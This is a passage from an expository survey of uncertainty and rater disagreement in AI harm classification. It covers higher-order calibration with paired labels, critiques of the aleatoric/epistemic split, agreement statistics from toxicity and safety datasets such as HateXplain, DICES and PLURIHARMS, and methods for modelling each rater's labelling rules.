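In world B, the chance that two raters disagree about a post is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. Twenty pairs of labels would contain about ten disagreements in world A and about two in world B, so 40 paired labels can distinguish the two worlds, while a million single labels can't. The aleatoric part is 1 bit in world A, where no score could be better than the classifier's. It is 0.29 bits in world B, where the remaining 0.71 bits come from the classifier's failure to separate frauds from charities.

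Ahdritz and colleagues built on *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), in which Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues trained models to predict pairs of answers. The model could "cheat" by seeing one rater's answer before it predicted the other's. If the model already has the information it needs to predict the second answer, seeing the first doesn't improve its prediction. In world A, learning that one rater answered "harmful" leaves the prediction for the second rater at 0.5. In world B, it raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.905, because the first answer makes it likely that the post is a fraud.

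The size of this rise measures how far the true rater shares are from the score. Multiplying the score by the rise gives 0.5 × (0.905 − 0.5) = 0.2025, the variance of the true shares around the score. Its square root is 0.45, which is how far every post's true share in world B is from 0.5. In world A the rise and the variance are both zero. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model whose predictions for pairs match the observed frequencies must also get this variance right, on average, for the items it treats alike.

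They also tested other ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty on a simulated problem with plenty of data. In a region where the models could not fit the pattern, an ensemble of several separately trained models agreed on a wrong answer with high confidence. Paired labels revealed the error because they added information from outside the models.

Johnson and colleagues call their property "second-order calibration", a name that appeared earlier in *Second Order Calibration* (2015). The method in that paper needed a known formula for how observations scatter around the true value, which paired labels make unnecessary. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the pair method to numerical answers, which for harm could be severity scores.

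### Higher-order calibration

A classifier is calibrated in the ordinary sense if its scores match the label frequencies, so half the labels on posts scored 0.5 are "harmful". The classifier in the example passes this test in both worlds. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stricter test for predictors that output a mixture of shares of raters who call a post harmful. An ideal output for a post in world B is "half the posts like this have a share of 0.95 and half have a share of 0.05", while for a post in world A it is "all the posts like this have a share of 0.5".

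Let f(x) be the mixture predicted for post x, and f*(x) the true share of raters who call the post harmful. Let [x] be the group of posts that receive the same prediction as x. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, for every post x, f(x) equals the distribution of f* over [x].

By their main theorem, the aleatoric estimate for a post then equals the average true entropy of the posts in its group. The epistemic estimate equals the average divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between each post's true rater share and the group's average share. The theorem requires no assumptions about the posts or how raters respond to them, whereas the usual guarantees for Bayesian models require one of the candidate models to be correct.

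Both guarantees apply only to averages over a group. In world B, a perfectly calibrated predictor would still output the same mixture for a fraud and for a charity appeal. The developer would learn that most of the uncertainty is curable, but to tell which posts are frauds, she would need a classifier that separates them from charity appeals.

### The price of more labels per post

Nobody observes f*(x) directly, since a developer can only sample answers from it. Ahdritz and colleagues call k independent labels on one item a k-snapshot, so a single label is a 1-snapshot and a pair is a 2-snapshot. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if its output matches the distribution of k-snapshots in each group. They prove that a predictor that passes this test with an error of at most ε is also higher-order calibrated, with an error of at most

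ε + |Y| / (2√k),

where |Y| is the number of possible labels. With two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", the added error is 1/√k. The scale counts an error in the share of "harmful" answers and the matching error in the share of "harmless" ones, so 100 labels per post add at most 0.1, or five percentage points of rater share. Halving that takes 400.

Two labels are enough for some purposes. Brier entropy, another measure of spread, is 4p(1 − p), which is twice the probability that two raters disagree. Doubling the fraction of pairs that disagree therefore measures it, giving 1 in world A and 0.19 in world B.

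Pairs of ratings can't determine the entropy H in the same way. In a hypothetical world C, raters are unanimous about 81 percent of posts, half of them harmful and half harmless, and split evenly over the other 19 percent. Two raters disagree about half of those 19 percent, or 9.5 percent of all posts, exactly as in world B, but only world C has posts that divide people evenly. A third rater per post doesn't help distinguish the two worlds, because three raters fail to be unanimous about 14.25 percent of posts in both. Four raters do help, because they split two against two on about 7 percent of posts in world C and about 1.4 percent in world B. In this example, a developer therefore needs at least four raters per post to tell whether some posts divide raters evenly or all posts merely attract a few dissenters.

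Larger snapshots are also more expensive to learn from. For yes-or-no labels, Ahdritz and colleagues show that a simple procedure reaches an error of ε in a group, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of posts with k labels each is at least

2[(k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / ε².

For an error of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the requirements per group are as follows.

| Raters per post (k) | Posts needed | Labels needed |
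|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 10 | about 2,100 | about 21,000 |
| 100 | about 14,600 | about 1.5 million |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so a developer might need fewer. But they apply to each group of posts with the same score, and they rise steeply when raters have more options. With ten raters and a five-point severity scale, the formula gives about 139,000 posts per group.

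The procedure worked on photographs. Ahdritz and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 photographs with one label each. They then recalibrated it with half of a set of 10,000 photographs that each had at least 50 human labels, and tested it on the other half. Larger snapshots gave more accurate estimates of the aleatoric part, with a clear gain beyond pairs. The images scored as mostly epistemic showed familiar objects that people recognised easily, but from odd angles or in tight crops. Most of the images scored as mostly aleatoric were blurred or unclear.

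People rarely dispute what a clear picture of a truck shows, so this success is weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for harm. Harm is easier to study than medical treatment in one respect, though, because a developer can always ask another person whether a post is harmful. Medical researchers often can't collect a second label, because a patient's treatment has only one outcome.

### Torn raters and firm camps

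Even a perfect estimate of the rater share doesn't show whether individual raters are torn or firm in their answers. Suppose that 50 percent of raters call the sarcastic insult between friends harmful. Each rater might be torn and equally likely to give either answer on any given day, or the raters might form two firm camps, one that always answers "harmful" and one that always answers "harmless". In both cases, two people drawn at random disagree half the time, and the answers of a thousand different people, each asked once, look like a thousand coin tosses.

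Let q be one rater's personal probability of calling this post harmful, and q̄ the average of q over all raters. Two different raters disagree with probability 2q̄(1 − q̄), which depends only on the average. One rater asked twice gives two different answers, on average, with probability

2q̄(1 − q̄) − 2 Var(q),

where Var(q) is the variance of q between people. The gap between the two rates is therefore twice that variance. For torn raters, q is 0.5 for everyone, so the variance is zero and people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. For firm camps, q is 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25 and nobody ever changes their answer. If half the raters lean 80/20 one way and half lean 80/20 the other way, different raters disagree 50 percent of the time and the same rater 32 percent of the time.

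Having two raters label each post, instead of one, helps show whether the post divides people or the classifier is confused. Asking each rater the same question twice similarly helps show whether individual raters are torn or the population is divided among people with firm views. This requires each rater's second answer to be independent of her first, because a torn rater who remembers her first answer and wants to look consistent will appear firm.

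The developer can also tell opposing camps from torn raters by recording who gave each label and having each person rate many similar posts. Members of the same camp would agree about every teasing post, members of opposite camps would agree about none, and torn raters would agree with everyone about half the time. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) presents an algorithm that uses experts' labels to sort them into like-minded groups, and it recovered the correct groups from simulated data. The study also used 20,426 real expert predictions on 1,560 images. This method works only if the camps stay the same from post to post. If a person's firm view on one joke is unrelated to her view on the next, the developer can only learn that her view is firm by asking her about the same joke again.

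Raters could also report how sure they are. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, criticise the common assumption that all labels on an item are draws from one shared distribution. They distinguish between disagreement among raters, each rater's confidence, and each rater's reliability, which is lower the more often she gives incorrect or inconsistent labels. They knew of no real dataset that recorded all three, so they simulated ten raters whose confidence and reliability they controlled. A method that gave less weight to unsure or unreliable raters recovered the true label distribution better than majority voting or simple averaging.

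That result depends on the simulation having a true distribution to recover. Vasilakes and colleagues treat low confidence as a sign of measurement noise, even when it comes from a borderline case. This makes sense for a blurred photograph, where a sharper picture would settle the matter. But on Fine's account of vagueness, a rater who hesitates over a borderline harmful post has judged it correctly, and giving her label less weight would make the post look more clear-cut than it is.

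### Errors that look like vagueness

Mistakes can produce the same patterns of labels. World B would look the same if every rater agreed about every post but clicked the wrong button 5 percent of the time. Two raters would disagree about 9.5 percent of posts, and the aleatoric part would be 0.29 bits, all of it due to mistakes. The calibration theorem would still hold, because it concerns the raters' labels rather than their views.

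Asking the same person twice doesn't remove this problem, because a careless person changes her answer as often as someone who is torn about a hard case. They differ on clear cases, such as a threat to burn down a house, where only the careless person changes her answer.

| Raters | Two raters disagree about the insult | One rater changes her answer | Errors on plain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 50% | 50% | Few |
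| In two firm camps | 50% | 0% | Few |
| Clicking at random | 50% | 50% | Many |

Checking raters on clear-cut posts reveals general carelessness, but not mistakes they make only on hard posts. Someone who misses the sarcasm in "Great timekeeping, genius" may still read every threat correctly. If half the raters miss the sarcasm each time, the group's labels will resemble those of raters who understand the joke but can't decide whether it hurts. Labels alone can't distinguish these two cases, so the developer would have to ask raters what they thought the post meant.

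### What extra raters do to an even split

When n randomly chosen raters are used to estimate a share p, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points with 100 raters and 0.5 percentage points with 10,000. Adding raters reduces this error but does not change p.

Extra raters can nevertheless look like progress, because they make the majority label more stable even when people disagree as much as before. Suppose that 51 percent of the population would call a post harmful. A panel of 101 people will return "harmful" as its majority label only about 58 percent of the time, so a second panel might well reverse it. A panel of 10,001 will return "harmful" about 98 percent of the time, and a developer could report that repeated polls nearly always confirm the label. But 49 percent of people still disagree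 with it. The developer has learned which side is slightly larger, which would settle whether the post is harmful only if harm were whatever most people call harmful.

### More raters or more posts

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between many labels on a few posts and a few labels on many. Ahdritz and colleagues list a formal study of this choice among their open questions. The three imaginary worlds show why no single choice is always best. Suppose the developer can afford 1,000 labels and wants to estimate how often two raters disagree. The table gives the standard error of her estimate in percentage points.

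| Design | World A: every post splits raters | World B: 5% dissent on every post | World C: a few posts split raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 raters on each of 500 posts | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 raters on each of 100 posts | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Ten raters on one post provide 45 pairs of ratings, which is efficient when all posts are alike, as in world A. In world C, most posts produce no disagreement and a few produce a lot, so the estimate depends on how many of the divisive posts are in the sample, and covering more posts is better. But with only two raters per post, the developer can't distinguish world C from world B, however many posts she covers. She has to choose a design before she knows which world she is in.

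The image experiment suggests a compromise, with single labels on a large training set and many labels on a smaller set for calibration. The smaller set has to include posts on which the labellers' rules give different answers. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives each labeller their own labelling rule and defines the distance between two rules as the rate at which the labellers disagree. More data makes the estimate of this rate more precise, just as it does for an even split, but the rate also depends on which items the labellers see. In a simulation with two labellers who drew the line at different points on a scale, Venkatesh and colleagues moved a window of inputs along the scale in equal steps. The difference between the labelled datasets rose sharply when the window covered the stretch between the two lines.

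They call this a gating effect. Two raters who agree about stabbings and recipes but disagree about teasing will appear to agree completely in a dataset that contains no teasing. If the developer then releases her classifier on a platform full of teasing, she will have no evidence from her labels that the raters disagree about it.

### What "irreducible" depends on

Aleatoric uncertainty depends first on what the raters and the classifier can see. Textbooks often call it irreducible, and several recent papers object that this leaves out what the uncertainty is relative to. Suppose that raters who read the sarcastic insult without context split evenly on whether it is harmful, which is 1 bit of entropy. When they are told whether the two people are friends, 10 percent call it harmful between friends and 90 percent between strangers. The entropy then falls to 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits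 were irreducible only for someone who had only the text.

*JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty together, accepts this point but keeps the distinction. It notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but only by reformulating the problem. For a fixed set of inputs, someone who knew the exact share of raters who would call each post harmful would have no epistemic uncertainty, even about a post that splits raters evenly. This reply is sound, and the same reasoning applies to the labelling rule and the rater population. Changing either one changes the share, and therefore how much uncertainty remains however many labels are collected. A claim that disagreement about a post is irreducible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the information, the rule and the population.

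*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that two categories can't hold all the quantities that researchers put into them. On its account, the reducible part of uncertainty depends on the loss assigned to errors, the learning method and the way the developer gathers data. The loss matters even when the posts and raters stay the same. In world B, suppose that removing a post adds a loss of 1 for each person who finds it harmless, and keeping it adds a loss of 1 for each person who finds it harmful. Acting on a score of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.5. A classifier that could separate frauds from charities would cut this to 0.05, so 10 percent of the expected loss is irreducible. If keeping a post instead adds a loss of 9 for each person who finds it harmful, removing everything still gives an average loss of 0.5, but the better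 classifier cuts this only to 0.25, because keeping the charity appeals now adds more loss, so half of the expected loss is irreducible.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also stress that the entropy terms in the usual formula only estimate what unlimited data would reveal, and can be badly wrong when data is scarce. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) warns that estimates of epistemic uncertainty may also be uncertain, and reports a proposal to replace the two categories of uncertainty with a spectrum.

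Researchers don't agree on what "epistemic" means either. According to *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), some define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models, and others by the number of plausible models that remain. If a developer has ruled out all but two harm hypotheses, and those two give opposite, confident verdicts on a cruel but lawful eviction, her epistemic uncertainty about the eviction is as high as it can be under the first definition but nearly as low as it can be under the second. An ambiguity detector uses the first definition, so she can't tell from a flag whether she needs one more label to get an answer or a thousand.

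### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the sharpest criticism. Its main example closely resembles the email fraud that the violence rule and the interests rule classified differently. In Young's example, all the training data comes from one region, where the labels carry no information about a hidden yes-or-no fact. In a second region, that fact determines the labels. The standard formula counts all the uncertainty about the second region as epistemic, because someone who knew the hidden fact could predict every label there. Yet no amount of data from the first region reduces that uncertainty, while one label from the second region removes it.

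Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes, and Young proves that this definition contradicts the formula. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere reduces. Underspecification of harm, as in the fraud example, often belongs in the third category.

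Young also gives a numerical example in which the new kind of item is rare instead of absent. Suppose either 95 percent or 5 percent of raters would call email fraud harmful, and the developer considers both equally likely. The developer's epistemic uncertainty about the next rater's answer is then 0.71 bits. If one post in 10,000 is a fraud email and she labels randomly chosen posts, Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of that uncertainty remains after 6,000 labels. If she labels five fraud emails instead, less than 0.03 bits remain on average.

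This limit also applies to paired labels. Higher-order calibration guarantees only averages over posts like those in the calibration set, so pairs of labels on posts about stabbings and recipes give no information about how raters would judge fraud.

Young's results also weaken the link between epistemic uncertainty and disagreement among models. If training is thorough enough for every model to reach the best available prediction, each one predicts 0.5 on fraud, and they all agree. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small neural networks, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.37 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.23 early in training to 0.0004 at the end. Harm classifiers trained once on a fixed set of labels are closer to another case Young analyses, in which many models fit the data perfectly and the amount of disagreement depends on the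 size of the random starting weights. Young proves this only for simple linear models, so it is less certain for large neural networks, but it suggests that a threshold for flagging posts may partly reflect an arbitrary training setting.

Young rejects the objection that nobody takes the definition literally and that "reducible" means reducible in principle, by some data. Young argues that this objection concedes the point, since one must then specify which data, and that working systems do follow the literal definition. For example, some programs for choosing what to label next collect more data from the usual source when epistemic uncertainty is high.

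Bickford Smith and colleagues criticise the standard formula, but their tests give a practical reason to use it. Choosing which items to label by the epistemic term worked better than choosing them by total uncertainty, even though the epistemic term was the worse estimate of how much the uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that it tracks what a model will learn from the next few labels, which is what matters when a developer buys labels in small batches. That advantage requires the batch to contain the right kind of item, such as more fraud emails when two classifiers disagree about a fraud email.

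## Large rating datasets: who disagrees about toxicity and harm

Most datasets of toxic language come with a score for how far their raters agreed. A common one, Krippendorff's alpha, is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement).

For yes-or-no labels, observed disagreement is how often two raters of the same item give different labels. Chance disagreement is how often two labels differ when they come from items picked at random. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if their labels are unrelated to the item. World A in the previous section would therefore score 0 and world B 0.81. Kappa scores work similarly.

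Alpha also depends on how common toxic posts are. Suppose two raters disagree about 10 percent of posts. If half of all labels are "toxic", chance disagreement is 50 percent and alpha is 0.80. If only 7 percent are, chance disagreement is 13 percent and alpha is 0.23. Raters can agree about nine posts in ten and still have a low alpha when most posts are plainly harmless, because agreeing about those takes little judgement.

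### Toxicity corpora with a few raters per comment

*Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports an alpha of 0.5 among raters of comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. It cites other work in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached 0.38. Raters who scored 20,000 tweets on a four-point toxicity scale reached a kappa of 0.25, and agreement was low even among those who had experienced harassment online.

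Dutta and colleagues then compared several pools of people who had all rated comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about 1.8 million comments from news sites. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) found that each comment had between 3 and 4,936 raters, and that only 7 percent of comments were judged toxic by at least half of their raters.

| Pool | Agreement on toxicity (alpha) |
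|---|---|
| Original raters, 2017 | 0.14 |
| Control pool, 2022 (neither African American nor LGBTQ) | 0.24 |
| LGBTQ pool, 2022 | 0.27 |
| African American pool, 2022 | 0.20 |
| Six people with at least five years' experience of subjective rating, 2023 | 0.27 |
| Four people with one year's experience, 2023 | 0.40 |

The rarity of toxic comments may explain part of the 2017 score. The last two rows aren't comparable with the others because they come from only 50 comments, which Dutta and colleagues selected to cover different amounts of disagreement. In those two rows, raters experienced with subjective tasks agreed less than newer raters. Both pools agreed much more about profanity (0.59 and 0.81), which raters can usually recognise from the words alone.

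Earlier work had found that the African American and LGBTQ pools considered comments more toxic than the control pool did. Dutta and colleagues compared the pools by dividing the agreement between two pools by the geometric mean of the agreement within each. A result of 1 means that raters agree as much across pools as within them. The three 2022 pools scored between 0.80 and 0.84 against each other, so most of the disagreement would remain even if every rater came from the same group. The 2017 raters scored 0.57 to 0.66 against the 2022 pools, so replacing the whole pool lowered agreement more than did the differences in identity that the 2022 project was designed to study.

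### Hateful or merely offensive

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowd-workers as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that these raters disagreed about 48.7 percent of posts in the training portion. In the smaller test portion, they disagreed about 950 posts, and in 405 of these (42.6 percent) all three had chosen either "hateful" or "offensive". Raters disagreed most often about posts with the majority label "offensive" (68 percent), compared with 51 percent for hateful posts and 36 percent for normal ones. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters put the threshold between offence and hatred in different places.

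These percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion. "Offensive" lies between the other two labels, so raters can miss it by one step in either direction, and random errors would also produce the most disagreement there. In the other 57 percent of disputed posts, at least one rater chose "normal", so the raters disagreed more often about whether a post was a problem at all.

The words that HateXplain's raters highlighted to justify their labels provide better evidence. For the disputed posts that nobody called normal, Muhumuza and colleagues calculated the overlap between each pair of raters by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, which is not a reliable difference. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different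 labels. This counts against careless reading as the main cause of disagreement. However, a careful rater who is torn between two labels would also highlight the same words, as would one who misunderstood the difference between the labels.

Three raters per post are too few to tell these explanations apart. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two labels. If every post has a correct label and each rater gets it wrong one time in five, three raters will disagree on 48 percent of posts (3 × 0.2 × 0.8). If raters never make mistakes but 64 percent of posts divide people evenly, three raters will disagree on about three-quarters of those, which is also 48 percent. Either explanation could therefore produce a figure close to HateXplain's 48.7 percent. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the post. They add that without information on raters'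 backgrounds, they can't tell cultural differences in thresholds from personal ones.

One rater may also account for many of the splits. Arhin and colleagues found that one of HateXplain's 253 raters had labelled 5,730 posts, about 28 percent of the dataset. If this rater's threshold for hatred is unusual, it will produce two-to-one splits throughout the dataset.

Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three classifiers on HateXplain, one on majority labels, one on vote shares and one with a separate output for each of 106 raters. All three matched the majority label on about 80 to 83 percent of the unanimous posts and 55 to 58 percent of the disputed ones. One changed vote could often reverse the majority label on a disputed post, so no classifier could do very well on those. The classifier with separate outputs was no more accurate, but it was less confident when it confused "hateful" and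 "offensive" (0.50 on average, against 0.71 for the one trained on majority labels).

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the two labels with a scale, such as one to five, and predict that raters would then disagree less about borderline cases. Other datasets that use finer scales give little support for this prediction, although they cover different texts.

### Splits that persist with many raters

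The datasets with the most raters per item show about as much disagreement as those with five raters per item. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes one of them, DICES, which is the source of the flat-Earth conversation. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces another, DIVE, in which about 32 people rated each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. The agreement scores for DICES and for an older toxicity dataset by Kumar and colleagues come from *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025).

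| Dataset | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Demographic groups covered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, 2021 | Comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan | About 5 | Five points | 2,535 | 0.27 |
| DICES, 2023 | 350 conversations | 123 | Safe or unsafe overall | 48 | 0.24 |
| DIVE, 2025 | 1,000 prompts with images | About 32 | Five points | 30 | 0.24 |

A larger panel doesn't tend to raise alpha, but it gives much better information about single items. If half of 123 raters call a conversation unsafe, the split can't come from a few raters making mistakes about a conversation that nearly everyone considers safe. Panels of this size therefore rule out one of the two explanations that fit HateXplain. They don't rule out mistakes that many raters share, and the DICES figures include raters whom the researchers had flagged for unreliable work.

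Linguists had found the same persistent disagreement in natural language inference, a task unrelated to harm in which raters read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected 50 ratings per item and showed that the disagreements were reproducible, according to *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that the items came from five popular datasets with high overall agreement, which had hidden the items on which people persistently disagreed.

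Even a reproducible split can have several causes. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that some came from uncertainty about a sentence's meaning, and others from raters' biases or the task's design. A badly designed task produces the same split each time, so repeating it with more people won't expose the flaw.

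### A hundred raters on a finer scale

Most safety datasets contain few borderline items because their makers collect clear cases of harmful and harmless requests. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts (messages to a chatbot) on which people would disagree. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, at levels from 0.0 (harmless) to 1.0 (plainly harmful). In the example they gave the model, asking how a pin tumbler lock works is at 0.0, asking how to open basic locks with everyday objects is at 0.5, and asking for a quick, silent way to pick a house lock without leaving a trace is at 1.0.

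An algorithm selected 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, covering many kinds of harm and human values. It was designed to favour the middle levels, so 84 percent of the selected prompts came from levels 0.3 to 0.7. The dataset therefore can't show how often people disagree about the requests that chatbots receive in practice.

Li and colleagues recruited 108 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific and kept the 100 who passed every attention check. Each person rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that a chatbot had answered helpfully and accurately. The example for 0 was a question about today's weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a question about trafficking children across borders. People were to use their own values and judgement for everything in between. As a check, the study also included three plainly harmful prompts, which scored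 92 on average, and three plainly harmless ones, which scored 7.

The ratings generally rose with the level the language model had assigned (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). They varied most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided people asked which objects academic literature most often mentions in connection with self-harm, a question that could come from a student, a worried parent or someone in danger.

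Part of this pattern follows from the scale. Ratings that average close to 0 or 100 have little room to spread, while ratings that average near the middle can fall anywhere on the scale. But they don't have to spread, since all 100 people would answer around 50 if they saw a prompt as partly harmful to the same degree. The spread shows that people placed the same prompt at different points. Some of it must come from people using numbers differently, because two equally concerned people may answer 40 and 60.

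### How much a rater's traits explain

If different values cause the spread, a rater's background and values should help predict her ratings. Li and colleagues asked raters about ten demographic traits, such as age, education and politics, and used questionnaires to measure 21 psychological traits, including empathy and moral priorities. They then calculated how much of the variance in ratings (the total variation across all people and prompts) each set of traits explained.

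| Information in the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |
| Traits of the rater | 2.3% |
| Traits of the rater and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Prompt features, traits, and combinations of the two | About 30% |

Raters tended to give higher ratings to prompts about direct physical danger or crime than to prompts about psychological or social harm. People who had encountered more toxicity online or used social media more gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

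A trait share of 2.3 percent suggests that values are not an important cause of disagreement, but it may understate their role. Li and colleagues note that their design limits the share, because most of the variation lies between prompts. The prompts range from harmless questions to requests for help with crimes, and a rater's traits cannot explain the differences between them. If prompts accounted for 40 percent of the variance, for example, traits would explain 4 percent of the rest, or 11 percent with combinations included. These shares are larger but still small.

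A trait's effects can also cancel out across topics. If half the raters scored every question about weapons 80 and every question about drugs 20, and the other half did the reverse, everyone's average would be 50. Knowing which half a rater belonged to would explain no variance on its own, but combined with the prompt's topic it would explain all the disagreement. Li and colleagues tested such combinations and found, for instance, that liberal raters gave more weight to harm to children. But all the traits and combinations together raised the explained variance only from 27 to about 30 percent, so the traits they measured can't have large effects that cancel out across the topics they measured.

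Other values may still matter. Li and colleagues compressed the 21 psychological measures into three factors, which they describe as broad and only weakly interpretable. These factors may not capture a view such as "adults should be able to look up anything." Their prediction tests suggest that people have stable tendencies that the traits don't capture. Given 100 of one person's ratings, the language model GPT-4.1 predicted the rest of that person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 points when given the group's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement may come from detecting a person's tendency to give high ratings, which has little to do with values.

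No one in this study rated the same prompt twice, so the unexplained variance mixes settled personal views with answers people might have changed the next day.

Studies of other datasets also find that raters' traits have weak and unstable effects. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports regressions in which age had a strong effect on the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, but demographic traits had only a weak effect in DICES. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four English datasets of harmful language. Unlike most earlier work, they allowed for the fact that some raters are stricter than others whatever their background, and that some texts get higher ratings from everyone.

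When a few people supply many ratings, differences in their individual strictness can look like effects of age or other traits. In POPQUORN, one of the four datasets, 262 people produced about 13,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, using a five-point scale, with about nine raters per comment. If a handful of the oldest raters happen to be strict, each adds about 50 strict ratings, and an analysis that treats all ratings as independent will find an effect of age. POPQUORN's creators had found effects of raters' traits, but once Maurer and colleagues accounted for each person's general strictness, no trait had a reliable effect by itself. The same was true of a hate speech dataset with a three-point scale and four or five raters per comment.

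Traits did matter in combination with each other or with the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Hindu raters seemed to find posts with slang and misspellings less hateful, but this was an accident of their having received more such posts than other raters, and the posts were mostly harmless.

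The third dataset, D3CODE, has about 32 raters per comment from several countries, who rated toxicity on a five-point scale. Maurer and colleagues divided the raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The most consistent effect was that of a moral attitude, since people who put a high value on protecting the vulnerable differed from others in both halves. Both halves rated the same comments under the same instructions, so a single study's list of which groups disagree is not very reliable. However, Maurer and colleagues set a strict standard for an effect, which would make some real ones drop out of one half by chance.

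The only traits that had an effect by themselves in all three samples from the data by Kumar and colleagues were whether the rater was happy to see the comment and whether she thought the site should remove it. Both are nearly the same question as whether the comment is toxic, so they predict toxicity ratings well but explain little about why she found it toxic.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work which found that moral values and a rater's own rating behaviour predict safety labels better than demographic categories do. But data on values and rating behaviour are expensive to collect, which is one reason researchers still use demographics as a stand-in. A small effect of age or gender is therefore compatible with a large effect of values if values vary a lot within each age group and gender.

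### A rule set for each rater

Oesterling and colleagues tried to infer each rater's own rule from her labels with a four-step method. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

1. Build a list of concepts. A language model listed the words and phrases relevant to safety in a large set of chatbot conversations. After the researchers had removed near-duplicates and merged related terms (bullets and gunpowder became "ammunition"), 483 concepts remained.
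2. Mark which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average. The marks record only that a text mentions a weapon, for example, and leave open whether the mention is harmful. Any difference between raters must then appear in the next step.
3. Fit a simple rule set to each rater's labels. A text counts as safe unless the rules find evidence against it. In one version, each concept adds a weight towards "unsafe". In the other, the rules are combinations such as "mentions a drug and gives a dose", and any one of them is enough.
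4. Compare the rule sets, looking for rules that one rater has and another lacks.

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on five language models acting as raters. The rule sets predicted between 71 and 83 percent of a model's labels on new texts. The researchers then told one copy of a model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. As expected, the rules unique to the first copy were all about drugs, and those unique to the second were all about weapons.

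The last test used edited texts, because a rule can predict labels well by coincidence. If every drug recipe in the data mentions a kitchen, "mentions a kitchen" will look like a reason for calling a text unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues took texts that a rater had labelled unsafe, found the concepts behind the rule set's verdict, and had a language model make the smallest edit that should reverse it. They then asked the rater to label the edited text. If the rater's label changes too, the concept probably mattered to the rater. The raters' labels matched the rule sets' predictions for most of the edited texts. In some of the mismatches, the language model had only added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

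For DICES, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts for what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "asks a follow-up question". They fitted a separate rule set to each of the 123 raters' labels and another to the safety experts' labels. Three patterns stood out among the rules that appeared in a rater's set but not in the experts' set.

| Rule that some raters followed | Diagnosis | Remedy |
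|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if the user says something harmful, even when the reply is fine | Task error, because the instructions were to judge only the reply | Clearer task instructions |
| Unsafe if the chatbot changes the subject without refusing or correcting the user | Unclear policy on whether deflecting is enough | Redraft the policy |
| Unsafe if the chatbot asks a follow-up question about a harmful topic | Unclear policy on continuing such conversations | Redraft the policy |

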